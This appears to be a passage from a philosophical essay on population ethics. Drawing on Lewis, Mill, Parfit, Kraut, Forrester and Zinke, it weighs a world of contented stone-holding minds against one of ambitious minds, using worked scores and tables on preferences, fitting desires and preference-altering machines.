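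A chooser's wish for ambitious successors is a first-order preference. To value such successors in Lewis's sense, the chooser must also want to have that wish. Suppose Tom recoils from stone-holders much as he recoils from slugs, and wishes he were less squeamish. He prefers the ambitious world but doesn't value it. Ada also prefers the ambitious world, and she wants to go on preferring it. She would be dismayed if she stopped caring whether anyone wrote novels. Ada therefore values the ambitious world, and if all of us would share her attitude under ideal conditions, then by Lewis's definition it is valuable.

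Lewis's requirement of full acquaintance helps separate conviction from disgust, but it could count against the ambitious world. Before Ada's attitude settled anything, she would have to imagine holding a stone all day without being bored, because the stone was all she wanted. She might still want there to be novelists instead, or she might stop minding. On Lewis's theory, the ranking depends on which reaction she would have, and nobody has answered that psychological question.

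The line between imagining something and being changed by it is also unclear. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a more compelling way to live. If Ada couldn't fully imagine wanting only a stone without coming to want only that herself, the ideal conditions would convert her. A defender of the ambitious world would have to exclude that kind of acquaintance, and it isn't clear how he could without assuming that Ada's present values are the right ones.

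Lewis's definition also leaves open who "we" are. He suggests that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and waits to see which hold up. The boldest is that all of humanity would be disposed to value it, and the most modest is that the speaker would be. Ada can likewise fall back on a narrower claim if some of her fellow choosers turn out not to mind stone-holders, but her claim then has less to do with anyone else's choice.

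### Ranking by preferences and ranking by welfare

Carlsmith says we can rank worlds by how strongly an idealised version of each agent would prefer them, or by how good they would be for everyone in them. The two rankings are easy to confuse because both assign each person a number, but they differ whenever somebody cares about more than his own good. In Carlsmith's example, Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. You can give each of them five units of pleasure, or give Sally nine and Bob none. If welfare is pleasure, the equal split is better, because it totals ten units rather than nine. But Sally and Bob would both prefer the unequal split.

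Ada is in a similar position to Bob. She can agree that the simple world contains more welfare, 10 million a year against 9 million, and still rank the ambitious world higher, because her ranking isn't an estimate of welfare. She can also accept Harsanyi's view, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, that we have no rational grounds for defining another person's real interests by our values instead of that person's own informed preferences. Ada doesn't want to fill the future with stone-holders, but she needn't claim that a stone-holder would be better off with a novel to write.

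Carlsmith rejects the idea of combining everyone's preferences, including preferences about other people, into a single ranking. He sees its appeal, because an altruist who gives people something other than what they most want seems to be imposing his will on them, but he rejects it because of where it leads. He imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems with randomly chosen goals, while he rushes to satisfy those goals in a part of the universe the systems will never see. He also imagines distant sadists who want there to be suffering in a patch of desert they will never visit. If there are enough of them, the combined ranking favours the suffering.

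He concludes that altruists have to be a little like Johnny Appleseed, the American famous for planting apple trees. They offer people what they think is worth having, even though some people would prefer cherry trees. Creating ambitious minds seems less of an imposition, because someone who wanted a cherry tree and got an apple tree has some reason to be disappointed, but a stone-holder who never exists isn't deprived of a stone. Ada would be imposing her will in the ordinary sense if she proposed to turn existing stone-holders into novelists.

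### Counting wishes about other people's minds

Suppose we add the choosers' wishes to the sum. With *w* at 1, each stone-holder scores one more point a year than each ambitious mind. A chooser's wish of strength *s* adds *s* if we create the ambitious world and subtracts *s* if we create the simple one, so it reduces the simple world's lead by 2*s*. The table shows how strong each wish would have to be to cancel one year of that lead.

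| Minds in each world | Lead of the simple world per year | Strength needed, 100 choosers | Strength needed, 8 billion choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 5,000 | 0.00006 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 5 million | 0.06 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 5 billion | 62.5 |

If the future contains only a million minds, a very slight distaste shared by everyone alive today would be enough to favour the ambitious world for thousands of years. If it contains a trillion, everyone alive today would have to care about the choice more than six times as much as a stone-holder cares about its stone to make up for even one year. In a long and populous future, the preferences of future minds would almost certainly outweigh those of people alive today. The result depends mostly on the sizes of the two groups, which have little to do with whether stone-holding is a bad way to live.

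Some philosophers and economists would leave such wishes out of the sum. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his chances of admission, or because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin thought utilitarians should count only the personal preference. If they also counted the external one, a black applicant's prospects would depend on how much other people respected him, as well as on how many people wanted the places. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

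H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is a form of undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting is circular, but he accepts Dworkin's distinction for other reasons.

Harsanyi excluded fewer preferences at first. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. He therefore left out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Ada's wish would still count, since she bears the stone-holders no malice. But in his later paper, Harsanyi excludes all external preferences from the social sum, naming preferences about conditions in the distant future among them. That removes Ada's wish and leaves the simple world ahead by its full margin.

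Dworkin's reasoning seems to apply to Ada, because she is objecting to a way of life. But the black applicant loses a place at law school, whereas a stone-holder loses nothing if nobody creates it. If stone-holders already existed, it would clearly be unfair to give them less food because their neighbours found them contemptible. So Dworkin's argument is a good reason to ignore the choosers' wishes when dividing things among existing minds, but a much weaker one when deciding which minds to create.

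Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, gives a better reason for leaving Ada's wish out. Barry thought it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to treat someone else's judgment about social welfare as an ingredient in his own. If Ada wants the ambitious world because she has concluded that it is better, adding her wish to the sum means polling people on the question the sum was supposed to answer. Chang doesn't think this is contradictory, but he points out that it lets a mistaken theory influence the result just by being popular.

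This objection doesn't apply to Tom, whose squeamishness isn't an opinion about anything. So the wishes Lewis would call valuing are the ones that fit least well into a sum, which is awkward for the present view. Its defender should therefore say that Ada ranks the worlds by what she values, and that everyone else has to do the same, instead of treating her wish as one entry among many.

### Stone-holders as judges

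If everyone ranks worlds this way, the stone-holders can too. Suppose someone gives a hundred of them the ability to compare worlds and a preference for minds like their own. They are then no longer the simple minds of the original example, who have no preferences about such things. They learn about the ambitious minds, who fail at four things in ten and keep trying, and they find the idea appalling. They are glad to feel this way, and imagining ambition as fully as they can doesn't change the feeling. Their ranking passes every test that Ada's does, but it puts the simple world first. Each group then seems simply to prefer its own kind.

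A similar problem arises between generations. A reader of the post on complex values pointed out that older people fought hard against many of the changes that produced today's society. If the wishes of people in 1300 had decided which minds should exist today, they might well have ruled out most of us. The post's author replied that these changes had allowed a fuller expression of human nature. He said he could accept a future society that made him uncomfortable, as long as creatures with something like human nature chose it. He objected to discarding human nature and starting again.

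The reader doubted that history has a direction of this kind, because each generation judges progress by the ideals it grew up with. People could return to old ideals and believe at every step that they were making progress. This may be too sceptical, since most of us can explain what was wrong with slavery without mentioning our upbringing. But we would explain it by what slavery does to people, which is a better reason than that we happen to disapprove of it.

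The rule could be made less parochial by requiring very little of future minds. The post approvingly cites a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that any intelligent creature should have consciousness, sympathy and a capacity for boredom. A creature without boredom, he said, might play the same screen of the same video game over and over. Stone-holders would clearly fail this test. But the reader asked why a creature that never meets anyone needs sympathy, and why variety has to exist within each mind. A million simple minds, each devoted to a different object, might be more varied as a group than a million novelists. It is hard to answer him without saying that there is something good about a mind that gets bored, and stone-holders would not agree if asked.

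### Whether partiality is a fault

An anti-realist about value thinks that nothing is good or bad independently of what someone values or would value. An anti-realist can accept that Ada is partial and deny that this is an objection, because calling her partial suggests that she has departed from some neutral ranking, and the anti-realist thinks there isn't one. Carlsmith compares this outlook to polytheism, with a god of joy and love, a god of paperclips and a god of stamps. He says we can neither serve them all nor sensibly take their average, but people with different gods still have good reasons to trade and live in peace.

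The anti-realist can also point out that Ada's wish isn't selfish, since she won't live in either world. She also doesn't have to think that ambition matters only as long as people approve of it. Suppose someone plans to put a drug in the water tonight that will make everyone value stone-holding. Judging by what she values today, Ada can say that the drug would make people choose a worse future, and she can try to stop it. If she fails, she will oppose the antidote just as firmly tomorrow, and the anti-realist can't say that she was right the first time.

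People probably mean more than this when they call the simple world worse. In another part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the philosopher Michael Smith (1989) contrasts morality with etiquette. People who care about etiquette avoid someone who ignores it because they think he isn't one of them, but they don't really think he is making a mistake. Smith argues that moral criticism, by contrast, implies that the person has failed to respond to reasons available to him. On the anti-realist's account, Ada's objection to a world of stone-holders seems closer to etiquette, because she can decline to create them but can't say that a stone-holder who prefers its own world has overlooked anything.

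Smith's own dispositional theory would let her say this. In his view, an act is right if we would want to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason, and any rational creature who deliberated that way would come to want the same thing. One such principle, he says, is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. Smith disagrees with Lewis, who thought that calling a requirement rational was only juggling with terms. If some such principle favoured ambitious minds, stone-holders who ranked their own world first would be reasoning badly.

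But it is much easier to believe that any rational creature should care about pain than that any rational creature should want novelists to exist. Smith's own example may even favour the stone-holders, if failing at four goals in ten is painful. Smith concedes that if no principles about what any rational creature should want are valid, then judgments that an act is right are, strictly speaking, all false. He suggests that we might then fall back on a theory that makes rightness relative, which would return Ada to the anti-realist's position.

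A realist, who thinks some things are good whatever anyone values, can treat the choosers' wishes as evidence. If thoughtful people keep preferring the ambitious world after imagining both worlds as well as they can, they may have noticed something good about ambition. But the stone-holders' preference for their own world would be evidence too, so the realist needs a reason to trust Ada's judgment over theirs. He might say that ambition is worth more than holding a stone and that Ada can see this. In that case, the ambitious world is better because of the worth of ambition, whatever Ada wishes, and all hundred choosers would have been wrong if they had preferred the stones.

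## The view that some things are better to want than others

On this view, the good of satisfying a preference depends partly on what the preference is for. If ambition is worth more than holding a stone, it doesn't matter what the choosers wish or whether the ambitious minds approve of themselves. The simple world is worse because its minds want nothing that is much worth having and lack most things that are. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how we could know that some things are better to want, and how far this should reduce the stone-holder's score of 10.

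### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable for their own sake, a view critics had called a doctrine fit for pigs. Utilitarians had usually answered that mental pleasures are longer-lasting, safer and cheaper than bodily ones. That answer wouldn't help the ambitious world, since few pleasures are safer or cheaper than holding a stone. Mill went further and held that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, whatever their amount, and he proposed a test for telling which.

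Mill thinks we should judge which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other, he thinks we are justified in calling it higher in quality. He believes that few people would agree to become an animal in exchange for all the pleasures an animal can have, and that no intelligent person would agree to be a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. If the fool disagrees, Mill thinks this is because he knows only his own side of the question.

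Mill can therefore grant that the stone-holders are more content. A being with small capacities has the best chance of satisfying them fully, but he thinks confusing contentment with happiness is a mistake.

Probably no one is qualified to judge between the two worlds. Mill requires judges who know both ways of living equally well and can enjoy both equally. A novelist who spent a week holding a stone would learn only what that is like for a novelist, and would probably be bored. Someone who could fully enjoy both lives would have capacities that no stone-holder has, so she wouldn't know what holding a stone is like for a stone-holder either. Mill's claim that one party knows both sides is plausible about a man who drinks and also reads poetry, but it is much less plausible that Socrates knows what it is like to be a pig.

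A novelist who became a stone-holder would have lived both lives, and she would say she preferred the stone. Mill's reply to such witnesses is that people who give up noble pursuits for idle ones have usually first lost the capacity for nobler feelings, often because their work left them no time to exercise it. That is believable about tired people and certainly true of the novelist, whose operation removed her ambitions. But if losing a capacity disqualifies her from judging between the two lives, the rest of us should be disqualified too, because we have never had a stone-holder's undivided desire.

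Mill also explains why people refuse to sink to a lower kind of life. He thinks their motive is best called a sense of dignity, and that this is an essential part of happiness for anyone in whom it is strong. This explains why an ambitious mind would hate to become a stone-holder, but not what is wrong with the stone-holder's life, since a stone-holder has no sense of dignity to offend.

Mill reasonably asks his critics how anyone could decide which of two pains is sharper, except by consulting people who have felt both. Nobody has felt both a stone-holder's desire and a wish to prove a theorem, so the lack of qualified judges is also a problem for the desire strengths in the original table.

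### Enough oysters

Even if a year of ambition is better than a year of stone-holding, enough stone-holding might make up the difference. J. M. E. McTaggart, whom Heathwood quotes on people's difficulty in imagining very long times, accepted an extreme version of this. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut 2017) describes McTaggart's example, which compares an "oyster-like" life, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, to a million-year human life with knowledge, virtue, love and whatever else makes a life good. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better.

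McTaggart took the same view of populations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he accepted that a very large number of lives barely worth living could be better than far fewer splendid ones. He knew that some moralists would find this repugnant but saw no reason to think they would be right. This bears on the earlier possibility that the real choice is between ten million stone-holders and one million ambitious minds.

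McTaggart made an exception for love. He thought some finite amount of love is better than any amount of any other good, because the value of other goods approaches a limit and the value of love does not. If so, a human life with that much love would be better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lived. His claim about the oyster therefore seems to hold only if the human life contains less love than that, even over a million years.

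Kraut rejects McTaggart's conclusion and considers several ways to avoid it. An oyster may want to eat now, but it has no idea of itself as something that lasts. Perhaps, then, it has one good today and another tomorrow, but never more good over time, since it can't add them up or care about the total. This might stop us from adding up the years of a single stone-holder, but not from adding up different stone-holders, because nobody in the ambitious world experiences that world's total either.

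Each further stretch of the same simple pleasure may also add less than the one before. Suppose a stone-holder's first year is worth 10, its second 5, its third 2.5, and so on. Its total never reaches 20, and an ambitious mind whose years are each worth 4 overtakes it in the fifth year. But someone who wanted to produce as much value as possible could make stone-holders that lived for only one year, each worth 10.

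Kraut prefers to say that goods belong to different orders, so that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. He compares a student who writes a few A papers with one who writes many C papers. The second is the worse student, however many papers he writes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a student's rank measures how well he writes, not the total value of his papers. Someone who needed a thousand competent summaries might well hire the second student.

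Kraut doesn't think his view needs an explanation. He judges from his experience of mildly pleasant tastes that no number of days spent tasting them would add up to a good human life. He also gives reasons why human experience is so valuable. Someone absorbed in a painting looks at colours and shapes, wonders what the figures are doing, feels several emotions and doubts whether he has understood the artist. All these things together make the experience good, and pleasure is only one of them.

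This seems right about McTaggart's oyster, which feels only the faintest pleasure. BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* presents a later version, in which a soul in heaven must choose between Haydn's life and an oyster's, and the oyster's pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. A stone-holder isn't obviously like either oyster, because it has a satisfied desire five times as strong as any of the ambitious mind's. Kraut can't learn much about satisfying a desire that strong from his experience of bland tastes.

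His view might also change the ambitious mind's score. He thinks frustration and anxiety can deepen a life when they belong to a larger whole, because many of our best experiences involve overcoming difficulties. If this removed half the badness of the four failures, the ambitious mind would score 12 − 4 = 8. But the difficulties people overcome usually belong to goals they achieved. A novel she abandoned after nine years may or may not have taught her anything.

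### Losing the best things in life

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) describes a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. These people never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If we add up whatever makes life worth living, a large enough population of this kind is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he rejects it for much the same reason that he rejects the endless drab life.

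Two things are wrong with this population. People's lives are barely worth living, and most of the good things in life have disappeared. Parfit separates the two by supposing that everyone enjoys one of the best experiences or activities once in a lifetime, and otherwise has only muzak and potatoes. He finds this less repugnant, but still finds it hard to believe that it would be better than ten billion excellent lives. So part of the original objection is to the loss of great art, creative work and the best relationships, rather than to how well anyone's life goes.

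Parfit calls the resulting view Perfectionism. It holds that a change is for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects. He imagines a series of changes in which the best-off lose a little and the worst-off gain much more. Mozart's music disappears in the first change, Haydn's in the second, and Venice after that. A Perfectionist has to object at the beginning, because by the end the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and nobody would refuse large benefits to the worst-off to keep that.

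Perfectionism gives a direct reason to rank the simple world lower, since that world has no music. A critic who takes this view can also accept the scores of 10 and 4 as measures of well-being, because the view is about what the world contains and not about what is good for each mind.

This view supports having far fewer ambitious minds than most critics of the simple world want. Suppose that a world contains 999,000 stone-holders and 1,000 ambitious minds who keep orchestras and mathematics going. Its total is 9,994,000 a year, nearly as high as the simple world's, and it may lose none of the best things. People who dislike the simple world would probably dislike this one almost as much.

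Parfit saw other problems for Perfectionists. They must not treat creating masterpieces as always more important than preventing great suffering. Also, a range of music connects Mozart to muzak, each piece only a little worse than the last, though the two may seem to belong to different categories. It is hard to see why the best should be worth more than any amount of what is nearly as good. Wants form a similar range, from proving a theorem to solving a crossword, doing a jigsaw, arranging pebbles by colour and, finally, holding a stone.

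Parfit wrote that the view at times seemed "crazy" to him, but he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, he held in his late papers that every life worth living makes the world better, and that the value of adding such lives never diminishes. He noted that anyone who accepts this can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by denying that enough small goods must add up to more than a fixed number of much larger ones. So he still needed something like Kraut's orders of value.

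### Wanting whatever happens

The philosopher Richard Arneson raised a problem for desire theories. If satisfied desire is all that makes a life good, people should form whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, so someone who could come to love either chess or breathing should choose breathing.

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester shows how a desire theorist might reach this view. Suppose you can acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Each desire favours the future in which you have it, so neither settles the choice. But woodworking is much easier to arrange, which seems to break the tie. If desires that are easier to satisfy are better to have, then the best ones to have are those that are already satisfied.

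Forrester considers a desire machine that uses minor brain surgery to make you want everything that happens. You then go on living in the real world, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, who gets a simulation. (Zinke imagines a similar machine.) Nothing frustrates you any more, but you also have no reason to change anything, and you sink into lethargy. Forrester asks only whether this would be good for you, leaving morality aside, and thinks it clearly would not, although a desire theory implies that it would.

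Judging the change by the desires you had beforehand would avoid this result, but it would also make nearly every other change in desires a mistake. A child who wants to be an astronaut is less likely to become one after losing that desire, so by this standard most adults were wrong to give up the ambitions they had at six.

Hume thought no desire was more correct than any other. Some of his followers suggest a compromise, adding that a person's desires should be coherent. For example, she shouldn't want something she knows to be impossible, or want a drug while wanting not to want it. On this proposal, a change of desire is rational if it makes her desires more coherent. Second-order preferences would then help determine which changes are rational, and using the machine would be irrational because what it gives her isn't a coherent development of what she wanted before.

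Forrester has three objections. The proposal copies a familiar account of how people revise their beliefs, but observation keeps giving people new information about what to believe, and it is unclear what would do the same for desires. Dorsey suggests that people's judgements about the lives they have actually lived could do this. Those judgements wouldn't rule out the machine, because anyone who had been through it would judge her life to be going very well. Each person also has only one life to report on, which provides little data.

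The next objection is that the coherence test fails in other cases. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet nothing went wrong. A person with no desires at all is coherent, but she would surely be better off with some. Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. One could answer that growing up happens in small steps that each make sense at the time. But a slower desire machine could also work in small steps, as Heathwood's complacency pill does.

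Finally, coherence shows at most that you ought not to enter the machine, not that you would be worse off inside, where more of your desires are satisfied. Forrester thinks a theory should imply both, because he can't see what could make an act imprudent except its effect on your well-being. Heathwood would be less troubled by this, since he thinks it can be rational to refuse a better life.

The objections apply even more clearly to the simple world. A stone-holder has only one desire, which can't conflict with any other, so it violates no rule of coherence.

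### Fitting desires

Forrester proposes that desires, like many other attitudes, can fit their objects or fail to. Fear is fitting when its object could harm you, and admiration is fitting when its object is admirable. On his account, a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object is worth desiring, and the more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to your well-being.

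Someone who has been through the desire machine wants every injustice that occurs, and satisfying those desires does her little or no good. She also never wants anything to be different, so she never takes up a project. Forrester considers this complacency unfitting too. The machine leaves her with far more satisfied desires than before, but their weighted sum is lower.

It isn't certain that every desire represents its object as good. Someone who can't stop picking at a scab may see nothing good in doing it. But the proposal could work even if some desires are like this, as long as some things are more worth wanting than others.

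In the running example, let the desire for a stone have fittingness *f* and each of the ambitious mind's goals have fittingness 1. Forrester describes well-being as a weighted sum of satisfied desires and doesn't say what to subtract for frustrated ones. If we subtract nothing, the ambitious mind scores 12 and the stone-holder scores 10*f*, so the ambitious mind is ahead even when *f* is 1. This is too lenient, since a mind that achieved six goals out of a thousand would also score 12. If we subtract frustrated desires in the usual way, the ambitious mind scores 4 and the stone-holder still scores 10*f*, so the simple world ranks lower when *f* is below 0.4.

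How much of a discount this requires depends on how often the ambitious minds succeed.

| Goals met out of ten | Ambitious mind | Simple world ranks lower when |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | never, unless *f* is negative |
| 6 | +4 | *f* is below 0.4 |
| 7 | +8 | *f* is below 0.8 |
| 8 | +12 | *f* is anything up to 1 |

So the view doesn't imply that ambition is always better. If the ambitious minds met only four of their goals, they would score −4, and a world of minds with a satisfied but completely worthless desire would rank higher, at 0. The number of minds matters too. A million ambitious minds rank above ten million stone-holders only if *f* is below 0.04. Kraut gives a reason to think that no quantity of a less fitting satisfaction could outweigh the rest, but Forrester does not.

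### Where the number could come from

One basis for this view might be a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, important knowledge, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. A life without these could be poor even if it were full of satisfied desires for other things. A stone-holder that enjoys its stone has pleasure and perhaps nothing else on the list. The article also cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones, a standard by which holding a stone hardly counts.

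But difficulty can't be the whole standard. Parfit borrows Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, although he could do important work in applied mathematics. Counting every blade in a large lawn takes a long time and is difficult. Most people who think his life would go better if he did the mathematics are judging the purpose of the effort.

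Weighting by difficulty could also lower the ambitious minds' score, since they presumably fail most often at the hardest goals. Suppose the four goals they miss have fittingness 1 and the six they meet have fittingness 0.6. Their score is then 7.2 − 8 = −0.8, and the simple world ranks higher even if *f* is zero.

In principle, we could find a value for *f* by asking Mill's judges, who have known both activities, how many years of satisfied stone-holding would make up for losing a year of writing novels. But if they answered as Mill expected, that no number of years would be enough, their answer would support Kraut's separate orders and not a value for *f*. In practice, the people we can ask have never been stone-holders, so they can't make the comparison from experience.

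Someone who chooses a value below 0.4 because it gives the ranking he already believes is reasoning in a circle, and hasn't explained why the simple world is worse. He needs a standard that he would also apply to cases where he has no strong opinion or dislikes the result. Such a standard might imply that a man who happily watches television every evening is worse off than a frustrated poet. Many people would hesitate to tell him so, partly because those who have claimed to know which lives are worth living have often been wrong and sometimes dangerous. That is a reason to be cautious about acting on the standard, but it doesn't prove that no standard is correct.

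The theory also gives up pure subjectivism, since how well a mind's life goes now depends partly on something besides its own desires. Forrester presents this as a modest concession, because what is worth desiring can differ from one creature to another. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, though not for him. But a defender of the simple world can reply that if it is fitting for a dog to want what suits a dog, perhaps it is fitting for a stone-holder to want a stone. Then *f* is 1 and the simple world again ranks higher.

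The critic can reply that dog food nourishes the dog, which would need it even if it lost its appetite, whereas a stone does nothing for a stone-holder except satisfy its desire. This difference is real, but to rely on it the critic must say that a desire is fitting only if its object is good for the creature in some way beyond satisfying the desire. He must then explain what that other good is for a mind with no other needs. If he answers that theorems are worth wanting for any mind, his view is less modest than Forrester's.

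### Second-order preferences as evidence

Parfit points out that desire theories and objective theories can agree that being deceived is bad for people but disagree about why. On a desire theory, it is bad for them because they want not to be deceived, whereas an objective theory holds that they want not to be deceived because it is bad for them. A similar point applies to second-order preferences if some things are more worth wanting than others. An ambitious mind's wish to have its goals is then evidence about their worth but doesn't create it, if the mind has that wish because it has judged the goals worthwhile, as Watson would expect.

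Suppose that a fever removes this wish from every ambitious mind. They keep working on their novels and theorems and succeed as often as before. On the view that second-order preferences carry extra weight, this would be a disaster. If the wish counted double, each mind would drop from 14 to 4 and fall behind the stone-holders. But if *f* is 0.3, each stone-holder scores 3, and the ambitious minds are ahead both before and after the fever.

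Strictly, Forrester's sum would also include the wish while it lasted, since it is a satisfied desire. If the wish is fully fitting, including it raises the ambitious mind's score to 9 and the threshold for *f* to 0.9. The ranking then holds for more values of *f*, but if *f* is below 0.4, it holds even without counting the wish.

A wish to be ambitious is better evidence that ambition is worth wanting when it comes from someone who has tried a quieter life than from someone who envies an ambitious cousin. If a million ambitious minds all went to the same kind of school, their views are not independent. At best they can tell us that their goals seem worth having compared with the alternatives they know, which probably don't include a life devoted to a stone. The stone-holders have no second-order preferences, so they give no evidence either way, and the lack of such preferences doesn't show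 that they are missing anything.

### Goods that nobody cares about

The subjectivist's main reply is again that nothing alien to a mind can be good for it. A stone-holder would get nothing from hearing a great novel read aloud, so it seems strange to call its life poor for lacking novels.

Parfit reports that some hedonists reached their view by asking whether knowledge or an awareness of beauty would be good for someone who didn't enjoy it and had no desire for it to continue. They answered that it wouldn't, and concluded that all the value must lie in the enjoyment. Parfit thinks they overlooked the possibility that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps what is good for someone is to know things, love people and be aware of beauty while strongly wanting to. Either part without the other might have little or no value.

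On this composite view, as on the subjectivist's, the novel doesn't benefit the stone-holder. The same is true on Forrester's theory, which counts only desires that the mind actually has. So the charge of alienation is strongest against the claim that listed goods benefit people who don't want them, which is not part of the composite view or Forrester's theory.

The subjectivist can still object that the theory judges the stone-holder by a standard as alien to it as the novel was. When *f* is 0.3, the theory deducts 7 points from a stone-holder that has everything it wants. Those points correspond to nothing in its experience or concerns, and no one could restore them without giving it different desires.

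In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood considers several kinds of desire that critics call defective, including pointless desires and artificially aroused ones. He argues that each kind either isn't really defective or is defective in a way that a desire theory can allow. For example, such a theory can object to a desire if satisfying it frustrates others. The desire for a stone is both pointless and artificially aroused, but the stone-holder has no other desires for it to frustrate. A desire theorist should therefore say that it isn't defective and that satisfying it counts in full.

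Parfit doesn't think a desire theory is saved by the reply that the grass-counter is too odd to decide between theories, because real people who knew the facts would prefer what is good for them. If we agree that an imagined person's informed preference could be bad for him, we have already given up the claim that his preferences determine what is good for him. The subjectivist does better to accept that the grass-counter's life may be best for the grass-counter.

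A critic can avoid the argument about alienation by returning to Perfectionism. He isn't claiming that music, mathematics or parenthood would benefit the stone-holders, so it doesn't matter that the stone-holders would have no use for them. But in the two worlds of a million minds, the presence of these things must then be worth more than 6 million points a year on top of what they add to the ambitious minds' well-being, or more than 1 million if the wish to be ambitious counts at its ordinary strength. A subjectivist will ask whom those extra points are good for, and the critic has to answer that they needn't be good for anyone.

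## What follows if the simple minds approve of themselves, or have no opinion

A critic who doesn't want to rely on goods that nobody cares about can go back to the inhabitants' own preferences. Unlike the stone-holders, the ambitious minds want to be the kind of mind they are. But whoever makes the stone-holders could easily give them a similar wish. Suppose each stone-holder also wants, with strength 5, to have exactly the preference it has. This is the approving simple world, where the extra wish is always satisfied.

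If second-order preferences count for *w* times their strength, an approving stone-holder scores 10 + 5*w* and an ambitious mind scores 4 + 5*w*. The stone-holder leads by 6 whatever *w* is, so the ambitious world no longer ranks higher when *w* exceeds 1.2, or at any other value. If only second-order preferences count, every mind scores 5 and the worlds tie. A maker who raised the stone-holders' approval from 5 to 6 would then break the tie in favour of their world.

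Weaker approval leaves the critic some room, though not much.

| Strength of the stone-holder's approval | Ambitious world ranks higher when |
|---|---|
| 0 | *w* is above 1.2 |
| 2 | *w* is above 2 |
| 3 | *w* is above 3 |
| 4 | *w* is above 6 |
| 5 or more | never |

The critic's position gets worse if the extra weight goes to endorsed goals instead of to the endorsement. If a goal counts for *m* times its strength when its holder identifies with it, the approving stone-holder scores 10*m* + 5 and the ambitious mind scores 4*m* + 5. At an *m* of 1.25, which previously made the two scores equal, the ambitious mind is now 7.5 points behind. The stone-holder may even be a person by Frankfurt's definition, if it wants its desire for the stone to be the one that moves it.

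Someone could also strengthen the ambitious minds' approval. If its strength were 12, with *w* at 1, the ambitious minds would score 16 and the approving stone-holders 15. But the ranking would then depend on whose approval had been made stronger, which has nothing to do with ambition.

### Changing preferences to fit the world

Zinke starts with cases where it seems right to make people content by changing what they want. A teenager longs to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help. If her parents want her to have satisfied preferences, they should interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk. Years later she wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé wants the sea. They can't afford both and won't go separately, so they can both get what they want only if at least one of them changes what they want.

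These cases count against a utilitarian who changes only the facts. Zinke rejects outright the opposite extreme of changing only preferences, because a starving man should get food, not a wish to die. She defends a view that allows both methods and on which only the total amount of satisfaction matters.

An obvious objection is that people have preferences about their preferences. The teenager may want nobody to interfere with her dream. Zinke replies that her parents should change that second wish first, so that it is gone before they do what it forbade. If a third wish protects the second, they should start with the third, and if the hierarchy has no top, they should change all the relevant preferences at once.

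This reply works only if a preference stops counting once nobody holds it. Suppose that in February the teenager wants nobody ever to change her dream. If her parents remove this wish in March and the dream in April, they have still done what she wanted nobody to do. Anyone who thinks a converted novelist's lapsed wishes matter will think the teenager's lapsed wish matters too. But a stone-holder that has approved of itself from its first moment never had an earlier wish to remove.

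Zinke notes that her method can't avoid violating a preference that nobody interfere with that very preference. Such a preference has no place in the hierarchy, so making the changes in a different order doesn't help. She isn't sure the idea makes sense, and thinks satisfying everything else could outweigh the violation anyway. If the novelist had such a preference, counting its violation once would only delay the point at which converting her comes out ahead, as counting her other lapsed wishes once did. A maker could also give stone-holders such a preference, and then nobody could turn them into novelists without violating it.

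Zinke's more serious objection to her own view involves a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want, as strongly as possible, whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she wants it to be even. Forrester asked whether his desire machine would be good for the person inside, whereas Zinke asks whether it would be right to use hers on everybody. Once attached, everyone would want the same thing, the world as it is. The view that only the total matters implies that we ought to attach everyone, and Zinke expects many people to find this hard to accept, as she often does herself. She adds that the total would rise further if the machine also created new minds.

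She considers a rule that would prevent this, which is to satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only if that is impossible. Under this rule, an ambitious mind with four failing goals that are out of reach should have those four replaced with goals it can meet. If the new goals are as strong as the old ones, the mind scores 20 for its goals, twice what a stone-holder gets for its stone. The rule is sensible for advising a friend, but it can't help anyone choose which of two populations to create, because neither has any actual preferences yet.

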